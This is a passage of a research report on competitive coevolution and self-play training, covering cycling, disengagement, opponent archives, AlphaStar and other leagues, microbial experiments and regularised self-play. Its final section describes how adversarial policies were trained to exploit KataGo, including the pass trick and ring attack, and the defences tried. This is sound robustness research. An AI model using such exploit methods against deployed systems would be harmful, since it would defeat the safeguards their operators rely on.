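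A strategy far enough to the west also loses to every member of any fixed reference group, so its relative ranking eventually falls to -1 whichever group the experimenter chooses, even though the stronger side has won every contest. This proves decline, which the theorems about larger pools don't, but only for a single line that drifts from the start and never settles. The proof also requires a game with this trap built in, and nobody has shown that real games contain such traps.

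Two changes to the algorithm avoid the trap if one winning direction is wider than all the others. The first is to generate many mutants and keep the winner of a tournament among them. The second is to accept a mutant only if it beats all of the last N strategies. As the number of mutants or remembered strategies grows, the steps concentrate in the widest winning direction, and the line moves forward. Funes and Pujals prove this fully only for symmetric games with three sectors. Neither change helps in a perfectly balanced game, where the line keeps wandering. Funes and Pujals consider perfect balance infinitely unlikely in a game picked at random, but designers of competitive games often balance the styles on purpose.

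### Mediocre stability and disengagement

Coevolution can also fail without cycling. Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack drew attention to "mediocre stable states", which Cartlidge's *Rules of Engagement* (2004) describes as equilibria that fall short of the best solution. In such a state, which this report calls stagnation, the agents do well enough against one another that selection doesn't favor change.

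Another of Watson and Pollack's games shows how agents can remain mediocre. Players again have ten numbers, but the number on which they differ most decides the contest. Noble reports that the players specialised in a few numbers at a time and that no true generalists evolved. A player gains little from being good at everything if one outstanding number settles most of its contests.

Disengagement happens when one population gets so far ahead that selection can no longer favor the better members of the other. If every predator catches every prey animal immediately, a slightly better prey animal scores the same as a worse one. The prey then change by chance alone until some become competitive again. Noble says that the simplest number game produced repeated disengagement when each player met one opponent instead of 15. Disengagement may also have occurred in the simulated ants mentioned earlier,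 where one side got ahead and the other never recovered.

Disengaged agents can lose strength because most random changes are harmful. This is erosive rather than competitive degradation, since the contests no longer select for anything. It is also fairly easy to spot, because one side wins almost every contest. A single pool that plays against itself is less prone to disengagement, because its members can't all be far ahead of one another.

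Cartlidge's remedy, "reduced virulence", rewards opponents for separating good agents from bad ones instead of for beating everybody. He found that this countered disengagement in simple and complex problems. Adding a method that maintains diversity also helped against mediocre stability and excessive specialisation.

The rules of a game don't determine which failure occurs, so knowing that matchups are circular isn't enough to predict what a pool will do. In *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, Bader-Natal and Pollack ran one algorithm on the intransitive number game and got disengagement, continual variation and what they call lock-in failure.

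### Predator and prey robots

Simione and Nolfi carried out one of the longest tests on agents that have to perceive and act. They used simulated wheeled robots with neural networks. Predators scored by catching prey quickly, and prey scored by escaping for as long as possible. They compared three algorithms, running each five times for 150,000 generations, with 80 robots in each population.

The standard algorithm works in phases of 100 generations:

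1. It sorts the 80 opponents into ten groups according to which agents do well against them, and picks the best opponent from each group.
2. It selects the ten agents that do best against these opponents and evolves them against those ten only.
3. It tests the ten evolved agents and the 80 original ones against all 80 opponents, giving more weight to results against strong opponents.
4. It keeps the best 80 of these 90 agents.

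The 70 opponents not used in step 2 serve as a validation set. If an agent has learned a trick that works only against its ten training opponents, it will do badly against these 70, and the algorithm will discard it. The two populations swap roles every 500 generations, so that the other side evolves.

The simplified algorithm keeps the validation test but picks the ten opponents with the highest average scores and weights all results equally. The "vanilla" algorithm evaluates all agents against all opponents throughout, which leaves no separate opponents for validation.

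The vanilla robots showed no historical or global progress. One of their 28 entries for global progress was positive, which is no more than chance would produce. Under the standard algorithm, historical progress continued until generation 130,000 for predators and 140,000 for prey, and global progress continued until generation 80,000 for predators and 120,000 for prey. The simplified algorithm did almost as well on these measures. Standard predators from the last generation scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation but 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. In tests between separate runs, standard robots also did better against vanilla opponents than against other standard robots.

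Simione and Nolfi attribute the success of the standard and simplified algorithms to the validation test, and the comparison supports them. A lack of opponents doesn't explain the vanilla algorithm's weaker results, because its agents met 80 opponents during evolution while the others met ten. But the standard and simplified algorithms also leave at least 70 of the 80 agents unchanged in each phase, whereas the vanilla algorithm can alter all of them. This slower turnover may explain part of their success, because old strategies remain in the population as opponents. An experiment that removed only the validation test and kept turnover equal would separate the two causes.

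The vanilla robots showed no progress, probably because of cycling, in which both sides abandon strategies and later rediscover them. Simione and Nolfi describe this as the usual outcome of such experiments. However, the published tests don't track whether individual strategies return, and they can't detect a decline because they are one-tailed. The complexity of the vanilla robots' movements showed no significant trend over the run, which is some evidence against a long decline.

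Nolfi and Paolo Pagliuca later compared training methods using the cross-test described earlier. This test can rank the methods, but it compares only their final champions, so it can't show whether a losing method's agents got weaker over time or never became strong.

### What a hall of fame can and can't do

The best-known remedy for cycling is the hall of fame, which Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew introduced in 1997. The program saves the best agent of each generation and tests new agents against the whole archive. Stanley and Miikkulainen point out that without this archive, evolution tends to alternate between a few simple winning tricks.

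The evidence for the hall of fame, an archive of past opponents, is mixed. Simione and Nolfi report that in earlier experiments by Nolfi and Dario Floreano, predator and prey robots evolved against a full archive did better and better against old robots but were less effective than robots evolved without the archive. A growing archive may lead agents to settle early on a compromise that works against the saved opponents but poorly against others.

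Random opponents avoid the bias of an archive but never get harder to beat. Simione and Nolfi cite research on the board game Othello in which agents trained against random opponents did much worse than agents trained against a small archive. A new agent entered that archive only if it beat every member, and it then replaced the oldest. This method suits games like Othello, where the result of a match between two fixed strategies doesn't depend on luck.

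An archive can't help an agent that has no room to store another skill. Stanley and Miikkulainen address this by starting with small neural networks and occasionally adding a neuron or a connection, so an agent can gain a new skill without overwriting an old one. In robot duels, these growing networks produced significantly more sophisticated strategies than fixed-size networks. Forgetting may therefore come from an agent's limited capacity as well as from its choice of opponents.

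### Language models that breed fighting programs

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a project of MIT and the company Sakana AI, is the clearest test of how memory affects cycling. It uses Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share one block of computer memory and take turns executing one instruction. A warrior can overwrite any part of that memory, including another warrior's code, and the aim is to make the others crash. Some warriors scatter harmful instructions everywhere, some copy themselves, and others search for the enemy before attacking.

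A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warriors and modifies existing ones. These programs evolve while the model's weights stay fixed. In each round, the system searches for a warrior that does well in a shared battle with the champions of the last K rounds, and the best one becomes the next champion. With K = 1, a new warrior faces only the previous champion. The full version uses K = 10 and works like a hall of fame.

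Kumar and colleagues first evolved warriors against a single fixed opponent, once for each of 294 human-written warriors. The resulting warriors were specialists. Together they could defeat or tie with 96.3% of the human-written warriors, but each one could defeat or tie with only 27.9% on average.

The researchers then ran many rounds from 96 different starting points. They measured each champion's generality, the share of 317 human-written warriors that it defeated or tied one-on-one. Average generality rose over the rounds for every value of K. One evolved warrior defeated about 80% of the human-written ones.

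Kumar and colleagues counted the rock-paper-scissors trios among the champions in these runs and found 77% fewer with a longer memory (K = 10) than with a shorter one (K = 1). This fits the idea that facing old opponents suppresses cycling.

The runs with K = 1 are the most informative about competitive degradation. Each newcomer had to defeat only the reigning champion, as in the example of the four champions, and circles were common. Even so, the champions became stronger on average against outside opponents, so a pool can contain many circles and still make progress, at least while it has a lot left to learn.

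This doesn't show that such a pool is safe in the long run. Each search started with all earlier champions as possible parents, so even with K = 1 the system could return to an old design that still worked, which a pool that discards its ancestors can't do. The runs were also short, perhaps too short for the champions to reach the near-steady state in which competitive degradation begins. And an average over 96 runs could hide a few that declined.

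The search within each round casts some doubt on Klimenko's suspicion that local competition encourages decline. It uses MAP-Elites, which sorts warriors into cells by how much memory they touch and how many parallel processes they start. A warrior competes for a place only with others in its cell. When Kumar and colleagues put all warriors into a single cell, the search did worse, particularly in later rounds, so local competition helped here. It may have helped because warriors in a cell don't fight each other for a place. The system compares their scores against the same set of champions, and such a comparison can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

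Warriors from independent runs also grew more similar in their results against the human opponents, although their code remained as varied as before. This trend was weak and appeared only in the combined data. It suggests that many lineages approach the same general-purpose way of fighting rather than cycling endlessly.

### Yeast and bacteria

Biologists can test for cycles in evolution by freezing ancestors and later reviving them to compete with their descendants. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* (Buskirk, Rokes and Lang, 2020) describes a case in which a descendant often lost to an ancestor.

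Researchers compared cells from generations 0, 335 and 1,000 of one yeast population. The generation-335 cells had a 3.8% fitness advantage over the ancestor, and the generation-1,000 cells had a 1.2% advantage over those from generation 335. The generation-1,000 cells should therefore have beaten the ancestor by about 5%, but they often lost, depending on how common each type was at the start.

The cause was a virus in the ancestral cells that makes a toxin and protects its host from it. By generation 335 the virus had lost the ability to make the toxin, but the cells were still immune. By generation 1,000 the cells had lost the immunity too, because nothing around them made the toxin any more. When Buskirk and colleagues removed the virus from the ancestor, the generation-1,000 cells beat it by 4.3% at every starting ratio.

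This is an example of forgetting, because the descendants lost a defence they no longer needed. They improved in other respects, so they were stronger than their ancestor against opponents without the toxin. The experiment also shows that a circle can arise from selection at two levels, since virus variants that made no toxin spread by outcompeting the original virus inside the cells.

The case may be unusual, because Buskirk and colleagues knew of no other confirmed circle along a direct line of descent. They argue that a well-known earlier report on yeast had probably compared separate lineages that lived at the same time. The changes involved were common, though. About half of the 142 populations they tested for the toxin had lost some or all of their killing ability, and about 10% had lost both the toxin and the immunity.

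De Visser and Lenski (2002) found no circles in a much larger set of contests in the bacterium *E. coli*, reported in *Long-term experimental evolution in Escherichia coli. XI*. They wanted to know why a population seemed to improve more and more slowly over 20,000 generations. Perhaps it was still adapting as fast as ever, and comparisons with the distant ancestor no longer reflected its gains.

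They took 21 samples, one from the start and one from every thousandth generation after it, and matched each against bacteria from five different times. They ran each pairing three times, for a total of 315 contests. If fitness is transitive, the fitness of a sample C relative to a competitor B should equal C's fitness relative to the ancestor divided by B's fitness relative to the ancestor. The fitness curves measured against the five competitors should then be parallel on a logarithmic scale.

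The curves were nearly parallel. The identities of the sample and its competitor explained more than 93% of the variation in the logarithms. Their interaction, which would include any circles, explained less than 2% and was not statistically significant. The population really was improving more slowly, but it wasn't losing ground to its ancestors.

These two experiments can't show how often this happens. Buskirk and colleagues investigated their population because it had lost unexpectedly, while de Visser and Lenski studied one of twelve populations in an experiment designed partly to keep such interactions rare. The bacteria lived in a well-mixed liquid with little sugar, where the main way to win was to grow faster on that sugar. Circles have far more opportunity to form in games with several styles that counter one another.

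## Training records of large game leagues

Nobody can calculate an agent's true strength in a large game, but developers have published measurements taken during the training of several well-known agents. AlphaStar, which reached the top league of human StarCraft II players in 2019, has the most detailed record. StarCraft II is a good test because many of its strategies counter one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors.

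### AlphaStar's three roles

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), each agent first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. Twelve agents then trained for 44 days and regularly added frozen copies of themselves to a shared league, which grew to almost 900 players. The twelve had three roles, with an equal number of agents for each of the game's three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg).

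- The three main agents were the ones that later played against humans. They spent 35% of their games on current main agents and 50% on stored players of every kind. The other 15% went to old main exploiters and to earlier main agents that they could no longer beat. Main agents never restarted.
- The three main exploiters trained only against main agents, to find their weaknesses. An exploiter joined the league once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or when its time ran out. It then restarted from the human-trained network.
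- The six league exploiters trained against all stored players, to find weaknesses that the whole league shared. They joined on similar terms and then had a 25% chance of restarting.

When agent A is due to play a stored opponent, the program draws opponent B with probability

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C)

where x_B is A's estimated chance of beating B and the sum runs over all candidates C. The usual weighting is f(x) = (1 - x)^p, which favours hard opponents, and more strongly so if p is large. The alternative is f(x) = x(1 - x), which favours opponents of about A's own level. AlphaStar used it for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling, because an agent learns little from games it nearly always loses.

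Suppose that there are three stored opponents and p is 2.

| A's win rate | Weight (1 - x)² | Share of games | Weight x(1 - x) | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 28% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.64 | 71% | 0.16 | 32% |

If A forgets how to beat the first opponent and wins only 40% of their games, that opponent's weight under the usual rule rises to 0.36 and its share of games to 29%. A therefore gets more practice against an opponent it has forgotten how to beat, as long as the estimated win rates stay up to date. AlphaStar's developers ran extra evaluation games to keep them current.

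The rule also stops an agent from neglecting an opponent that often beats it. If the program drew all stored players equally often, an agent could lose every game to one of them and still have a high average win rate.

### What the AlphaStar record shows

Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in shorter runs that used only main agents, one race and one map. The table gives each agent's Elo rating against a fixed group of test agents, and its win rate against whichever past version was hardest for it, averaged over the run.

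| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current agent only | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest most often | 1273 | 70% |
| Half current agent, half hardest past versions | 1540 | 71% |

Pure self-play was nearly as strong as the half-and-half mixture against the test agents, but on average the self-play agent lost more than half of its games to some past version of itself. This looks like forgetting or cycling, but it doesn't establish a decline in overall strength, because one rating per method doesn't show whether the agent was stronger earlier in the run.

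Adding exploiters also helped. The main agents' Elo rating rose from 1540 to 1693 with main exploiters, and to 1824 when league exploiters were added as well. The league's relative population performance rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%. Part of the rise in population performance is automatic, because the exploiters belong to the population being scored. The Elo gain is more informative, but the test agents included 20 league exploiters from the full run. Training with exploiters may therefore have prepared the main agents well for this particular test.

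The best evidence for the full 44 days comes from a fixed set of 17 hand-picked strategies, such as a very early attack, that the league never trained against. Agents trained to follow these strategies were used only for testing. The share of the strategies that the main agents beat rose steadily. (The chart's caption has this backwards, but its axis label and the paper's text agree with the description here.) This measure shows no decline, but it is coarse because a strategy counts as beaten whether the main agent wins 51% of the games or 99%.

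The comparison with ancestors supports the same conclusion. The main agents' ratings rose steadily in a tournament among all the league's players. At each point in training, the researchers computed an equilibrium mixture of all the players so far, and most of its weight was on recent ones. For example, one main agent entered the mixture on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents completely dominated it.

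This league contained many cycles of three players, in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first, each at least 70% of the time. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 cycles that included at least one exploiter, roughly 2.5% of all the trios that 900 players can form. Only about 200 cycles consisted entirely of main agents, whose newer versions consistently beat the older ones.

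One group, the main exploiters, did fall in rating as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because each exploiter started from the same network, trained on human games. Each had limited time to catch up with opponents that kept improving, so later exploiters could be rated lower even if they learned as well as earlier ones.

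In games against humans, the agents ranked on average in the top 16% of players before league training, in the top 0.5% after 27 days and in the top 0.15% after 44 days. The games were anonymous and the opponents changed, so these rankings don't measure how easily someone could exploit an agent by playing it repeatedly.

### Older opponents in Dota 2

Trapit Bansal and colleagues, who trained the simulated ants mentioned earlier, had already studied how old an opponent should be. Their program drew opponents uniformly from versions going back as far as a parameter δ allowed. At δ = 1 the agent always faced the newest version, and at δ = 0 it could face any version since the start. The runs in which one side got ahead for good used δ = 1. This finding concerns how to keep both sides learning, not how strength changed over a long run.

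OpenAI Five, which defeated the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Each older version had a quality score that affected how often the program chose it.

Berner and colleagues published the agent's TrueSkill rating, which is similar to Elo, over the course of training, but this record is poorly suited to detecting slow decline. The 180 days of training were spread over ten months because the developers restarted the run and returned to earlier versions several times. Developers have good reason to go back when an agent gets weaker, so any declines may have been cut short. The team also modified the network or its inputs more than twenty times, and the game itself changed.

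At the end of the run, OpenAI let the public play against the agent for four days. The agent won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or about 99.0% excluding games the humans abandoned. This test measured a fixed agent at one point in time, so it doesn't show a trend.

### Copying winners in Capture the Flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes the famous training run closest to Klimenko's model. DeepMind trained 30 agents together to play Capture the Flag, a mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena in which two teams try to take each other's flags. The agents played with and against one another on randomly generated maps, and the matchmaking favoured games among agents of similar skill.

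The program occasionally replaced agents that were doing badly with mutated copies of better ones. This method, called population-based training, resembles Klimenko's rule that the loser takes a flawed copy of the winner's properties. The preference for similar opponents also resembles his localised competition. Opponents came from the current population, and no archive preserved strategies that its agents no longer used.

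Klimenko's particle loses its properties after a single defeat, while here the program judged agents by Elo ratings from many games. Ratings put the agents in a single order, so the replacements can't form a cycle at any one moment, though a rating still depends on who else is in the population. The mutations were also milder. They changed training settings and the rewards an agent gave itself for events such as capturing a flag, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the agent's play. A bad mutation therefore slowed or misdirected learning but didn't directly damage a skill.

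The published ratings compare the population with strong human players and with an agent that acts at random. The population's ratings rose well past the human level, and Jaderberg and colleagues report no decline. One habit, following a teammate who carries the flag, appeared and then vanished midway through training. The agents may have forgotten it or found something better. Only matches between old and new versions, in situations where following helps, could show which.

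The researchers also looked for exploitable weaknesses, but only in a finished pair of agents. After practising against the pair for twelve hours, two professional game testers won only 25% of games. A similar test on earlier agents would have shown whether the agents became easier or harder to exploit during training.

### Later leagues

Zhang and colleagues list three later studies that refined league training for StarCraft. One difficulty was the amount of training exploiters need. *TStarBot-X* (2020) found that prioritised sampling was enough to keep the current agent consistently ahead of its past versions. However, giving exploiters as many training steps as AlphaStar did would have taken more than ten days per exploiter generation. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and the gap widened as training went on. A league can therefore lose the protection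 exploiters provide even if its rules stay the same, and an exploiter that fails to find a weakness may be undertrained. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) aims to address this problem by training exploiters with less data.

A single graphics card is now enough to train a league. Geles and colleagues trained the drone-racing agents described earlier this way in about 27 hours. The learning agent raced against about 55 of its own checkpoints and 20 fixed opponents, which can't drift along with it. Four of the fixed opponents had trained only for fast laps and ignored other drones.

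The most useful recent record for measuring decline comes from a small league. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents to play two-player Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. He tested checkpoints against one another and against outside opponents, including the open-weight language models Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B.

Two of his training recipes differed only in that one reserved at least 40% of its opponent draws for fixed opponents, such as a scripted bot and agents trained by other methods. The language models won 7.3% of games against agents from that recipe, compared with 14.8% against agents from the other. Yet the agents trained with more fixed opponents finished lower in a playoff among the 20 best agents from all recipes, with an average rank of 17.7 compared with 14.0. Selecting agents by their results against one another would therefore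 have favoured the group that did worse against the language models.

The next table follows the run that produced the playoff's winner. Each figure in the last column comes from 400 games.

| Games of training | Win rate against the other playoff agents | Win rate against the language models |
|---|---|---|
| 370,000 | 50.1% | 85.8% |
| 500,000 | 50.8% | 88.5% |
| 620,000 | 51.8% | 89.0% |
| 750,000 | 52.5% | 90.0% |
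| 870,000 | 54.5% | 92.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 52.6% | 86.2% |
| 1,120,000 | 52.9% | 86.5% |
| 1,250,000 | 52.8% | 88.0% |

An even earlier checkpoint, at 250,000 games, won 89.2% against the language models, so another million games of training brought no clear gain against them. The variation in that column could plausibly be due to chance, since a χ² test on all nine checkpoints gives a p-value of about 0.11.

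The drop after 870,000 games, even if it is real, doesn't fit competitive degradation, because the newer agents didn't beat the agent they came from. The checkpoint at 870,000 games won all 19 of its playoff matches, including those against the three later checkpoints.

The recipe without the reserved draws has a stretch that looks more like a slow decline. Its win rate against the language models went from 87.2% to 86.8%, 83.8% and 82.5% over four successive checkpoints, then recovered to 86.0%. With 400 games per checkpoint, a fall of that size is not convincing evidence of a decline, especially when one picks it out after seeing the results. Each combination of recipe and learning method also had only one run. The language models are weak opponents as well. Qwen3-30B did no better than even against a player that chose its moves at random.

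Ananda Kumar found circles in 15% of the trios among the top 20 agents. Coin tosses would produce circles in 25% of trios, so this figure is weak evidence on its own when many pairings are close. However, the lower-rated agent was clearly better in 26 of the 190 pairings, while chance would produce only about five such results among equal agents. The ratings therefore do conflict with some head-to-head results, but the outside tests show at most weak evidence of decline.

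### Strong agents without a league

Since 2025, researchers on several projects have asked whether stored opponents are necessary. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) compared training methods by exploitability on standard small games. According to Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, carefully tuned standard algorithms with a simple regulariser (a penalty on overly predictable play) performed as well as or better than PSRO and other specialised methods.

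Rock-paper-scissors shows why this can replace an archive. Suppose an agent keeps a score for each option and plays it with probability proportional to e^score. Every step shrinks the old scores by a fraction ητ and adds η × payoff, where η is the step size and τ the strength of the regulariser. Near the balanced mixture, each step multiplies the distance from balance by

√((1 - ητ)² + η²/3)

With η = 0.1 and no regulariser, the factor is about 1.0017, so the mixture spirals outward. With τ = 0.05, it is about 0.9967, so the mixture spirals inward. For small steps, the spiral turns inward when τ exceeds about η/6, so an agent that takes smaller steps needs less regularisation.

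This is the main idea behind Ataraxos, an agent for Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the types of each other's pieces. Ataraxos trained against itself with strong regularisation and large updates at first, then reduced both together (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). Without this reduction, a regulariser that pulls towards random moves would keep the agent from playing its best.

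DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego agent, also used regularised self-play but lost to most of the top-ranked players it met at the 2023 world championship. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. Niemeijer knew the agent wouldn't adapt and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

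Sokota and colleagues tracked Ataraxos's rating against a fixed opponent and report that it improved. But one opponent is a narrow reference group, and they caution that Elo is a flawed measure in Stratego. They also describe a failure that such a rating could fail to show. When they reduced the regularisation too quickly, the agent made rapid early gains, but its play became predictable and often easy to exploit, and it lost the ability to learn further. This resembles Klimenko's hidden degradation, in which a weakness grows behind a visible gain. Sokota and colleagues give no results against earlier versions, so forgetting might explain part of the weakness.

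Straka and colleagues used a method closer to plain self-play. Their agent plays Generals.io, an online strategy game in which each player sees only the area around their own territory. The agent trained for seven days on four graphics cards, playing only against its current self, with a bonus for keeping its play varied. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings while it was deployed and beat the two strongest human players 189-67 and 32-18. The deployed agent never changed during those weeks, so the standings don't measure how training affected its strength, though they do show that it held up against players who could study it.

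They deployed a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand updates. From 4,000 updates onwards, this average beat the newest network at every checkpoint tested, by 65 Elo points on average. They suggest that it preserves responses to opponents that the newest network no longer meets. If so, even this agent has a short memory, although its training opponents had none. But averaging also smooths out random fluctuations between updates, which could produce the same lead. Testing both networks against much older checkpoints would help to separate the two explanations, because only the first would make the lead larger against opponents from the averaged period than against older ones.

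### How a league blocks degradation

Stored opponents prevent a loss of strength from becoming permanent. In the earlier example of three nearly red particles, the decline from A to B to C could last only if A had disappeared before C arrived, but a league keeps A in storage. C always beats B and always loses to A, so of the two, AlphaStar's usual sampling rule would pick only A as C's opponent.

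An archive of past agents can't supply a kind of opponent that the league never produced. In Klimenko's simulation of benefit and risk, the population became vulnerable because cautious strategies were rare or absent. An exploiter could discover such a strategy and introduce it to the league before the weakness grew. Agents would then no longer meet only opponents like themselves.

Resets limit the build-up of harmful changes. An exploiter that restarts from the network trained on human games loses the changes its lineage has accumulated, and it may develop a style that has disappeared from the league. AlphaStar's main agents never restarted, but training penalized them for departing from human play. In the shorter runs, adding this penalty raised the rating from 1020 to 1400.

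These measures stop circles from driving the main agents backwards, but they don't make the matchups transitive, and AlphaStar still had three million circles. The protection may be what made AlphaStar's progress possible, so its success is weak evidence about a pool without such protection. The closest thing to a control is the short run with pure self-play, which lost to its own past versions but still had the human starting point and the penalty.

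Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent are better evidence that training without an archive can work. But both used regularisation and trained for only about a week. Competitive degradation begins after the fast gains end, and developers have little reason to continue a costly run that has stopped improving. AlphaStar's agents, for example, were still rising in the human rankings between day 27 and day 44, when their training ended.

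## Hidden weaknesses found by outside opponents

Exploiters in a league attack agents that are still learning. Researchers have also trained attackers, called adversarial policies, solely to beat a finished agent. An attacker doesn't have to play the game well, so it may expose weaknesses that a sensible opponent would never test.

### Simulated robots

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked agents that play two-player games between simulated robots. These agents came from the same project as the racing "ants" described earlier, and each had trained by self-play against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Wang, Gleave and colleagues note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that attackers in such games can often win just by causing small changes in the target's movements.

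Keeping a store of old opponents therefore didn't protect these agents, probably because none of those opponents behaved like the attackers. But the agents played worse than humans would, so more skill might have removed their weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tested that possibility on a program far stronger than any human.

### Training an attacker for KataGo

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo looks ahead before each move, and the amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. Wang and colleagues estimate that, without search, the version they attacked played like a weak professional, and that with more than 128 visits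 per move it played better than any human.

They trained the attacker as follows:

1. They froze KataGo and started the attacker as a random network.
2. The attacker played against KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it wouldn't learn to imitate KataGo.
3. When it looked ahead, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network but had no access to its parameters.
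4. It began against an early KataGo checkpoint without search. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later checkpoint or to a target with more search.

The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

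Repeating the training against the protected program produced an attacker with a different trick. This attacker builds a small group of stones that looks doomed and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

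The ring attack also worked against KataGo without the passing rule. It won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search, 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from lost games in which KataGo could still have avoided losing. With a billion visits for each position, it chose a losing move every time.

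Other programs have similar weaknesses. According to Wang and colleagues, *Approximate exploitability* describes an earlier attack that beat a replica of AlphaZero in 90% of games without search and 65% at 800 visits. The ring attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

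### A circle that includes beginners

The attacker is bad at ordinary Go. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and after more than 2,300 games on the public server KGS it ranked at about beginner level. So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the attacker.

This circle doesn't fit the idealised spinning top described earlier. Three players in a circle must all belong to the same layer, so a single layer of Go would have to stretch from beginners to superhuman programs. Czarnecki and colleagues may still be right that strong agents trained in the usual ways rarely form circles with one another, since that claim doesn't cover an attacker trained for one purpose.

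Humans can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose.

KataGo is harder to beat in ordinary play. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game series against KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that Shin started the second game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and won by 4.5. He had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

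### Defences that stop only the last attack

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker could not win any of 400 games against a KataGo network with search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the updated networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

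In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against KataGo. One beat the December 2023 network with another ring. A second exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a board position. Wu added positions from both attackers to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the ring attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the other attacker's fell from 91% to zero at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained a third attacker, which won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits by making the ring larger.

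They also tried two defences of their own. In the first, they alternated between training a KataGo network to resist the latest attacker and training the attacker to beat the improved network. In each of nine rounds, the network played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself. The final network beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, which is historical progress in Miconi's sense, but it still lost to new ones.

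The second defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might make it misjudge large groups. The transformer reached the level of top human players but was also vulnerable to ring attacks.

The table shows the best ring attack on each network. The last column compares the computation used to train the attacker (including any earlier attacker it started from) with the computation used to train its target.

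| Target | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with heavier search | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 97% | 72% (10 million visits) | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% (100,000) | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 35% (65,536) | 11–13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| After nine rounds of defence | 59% | 42% (65,536) | 26% |
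| Vision transformer | not listed | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The differences between the KataGo rows don't establish a trend, because the attackers had different amounts of training. For example, Wang and colleagues stopped the May 2023 attack early to meet a conference deadline. The transformer's figure in the last column is so high because the transformer itself had little training. (For the June 2022 network, Wang and colleagues give 14% instead of 10%, because they estimate KataGo's own training cost differently.)

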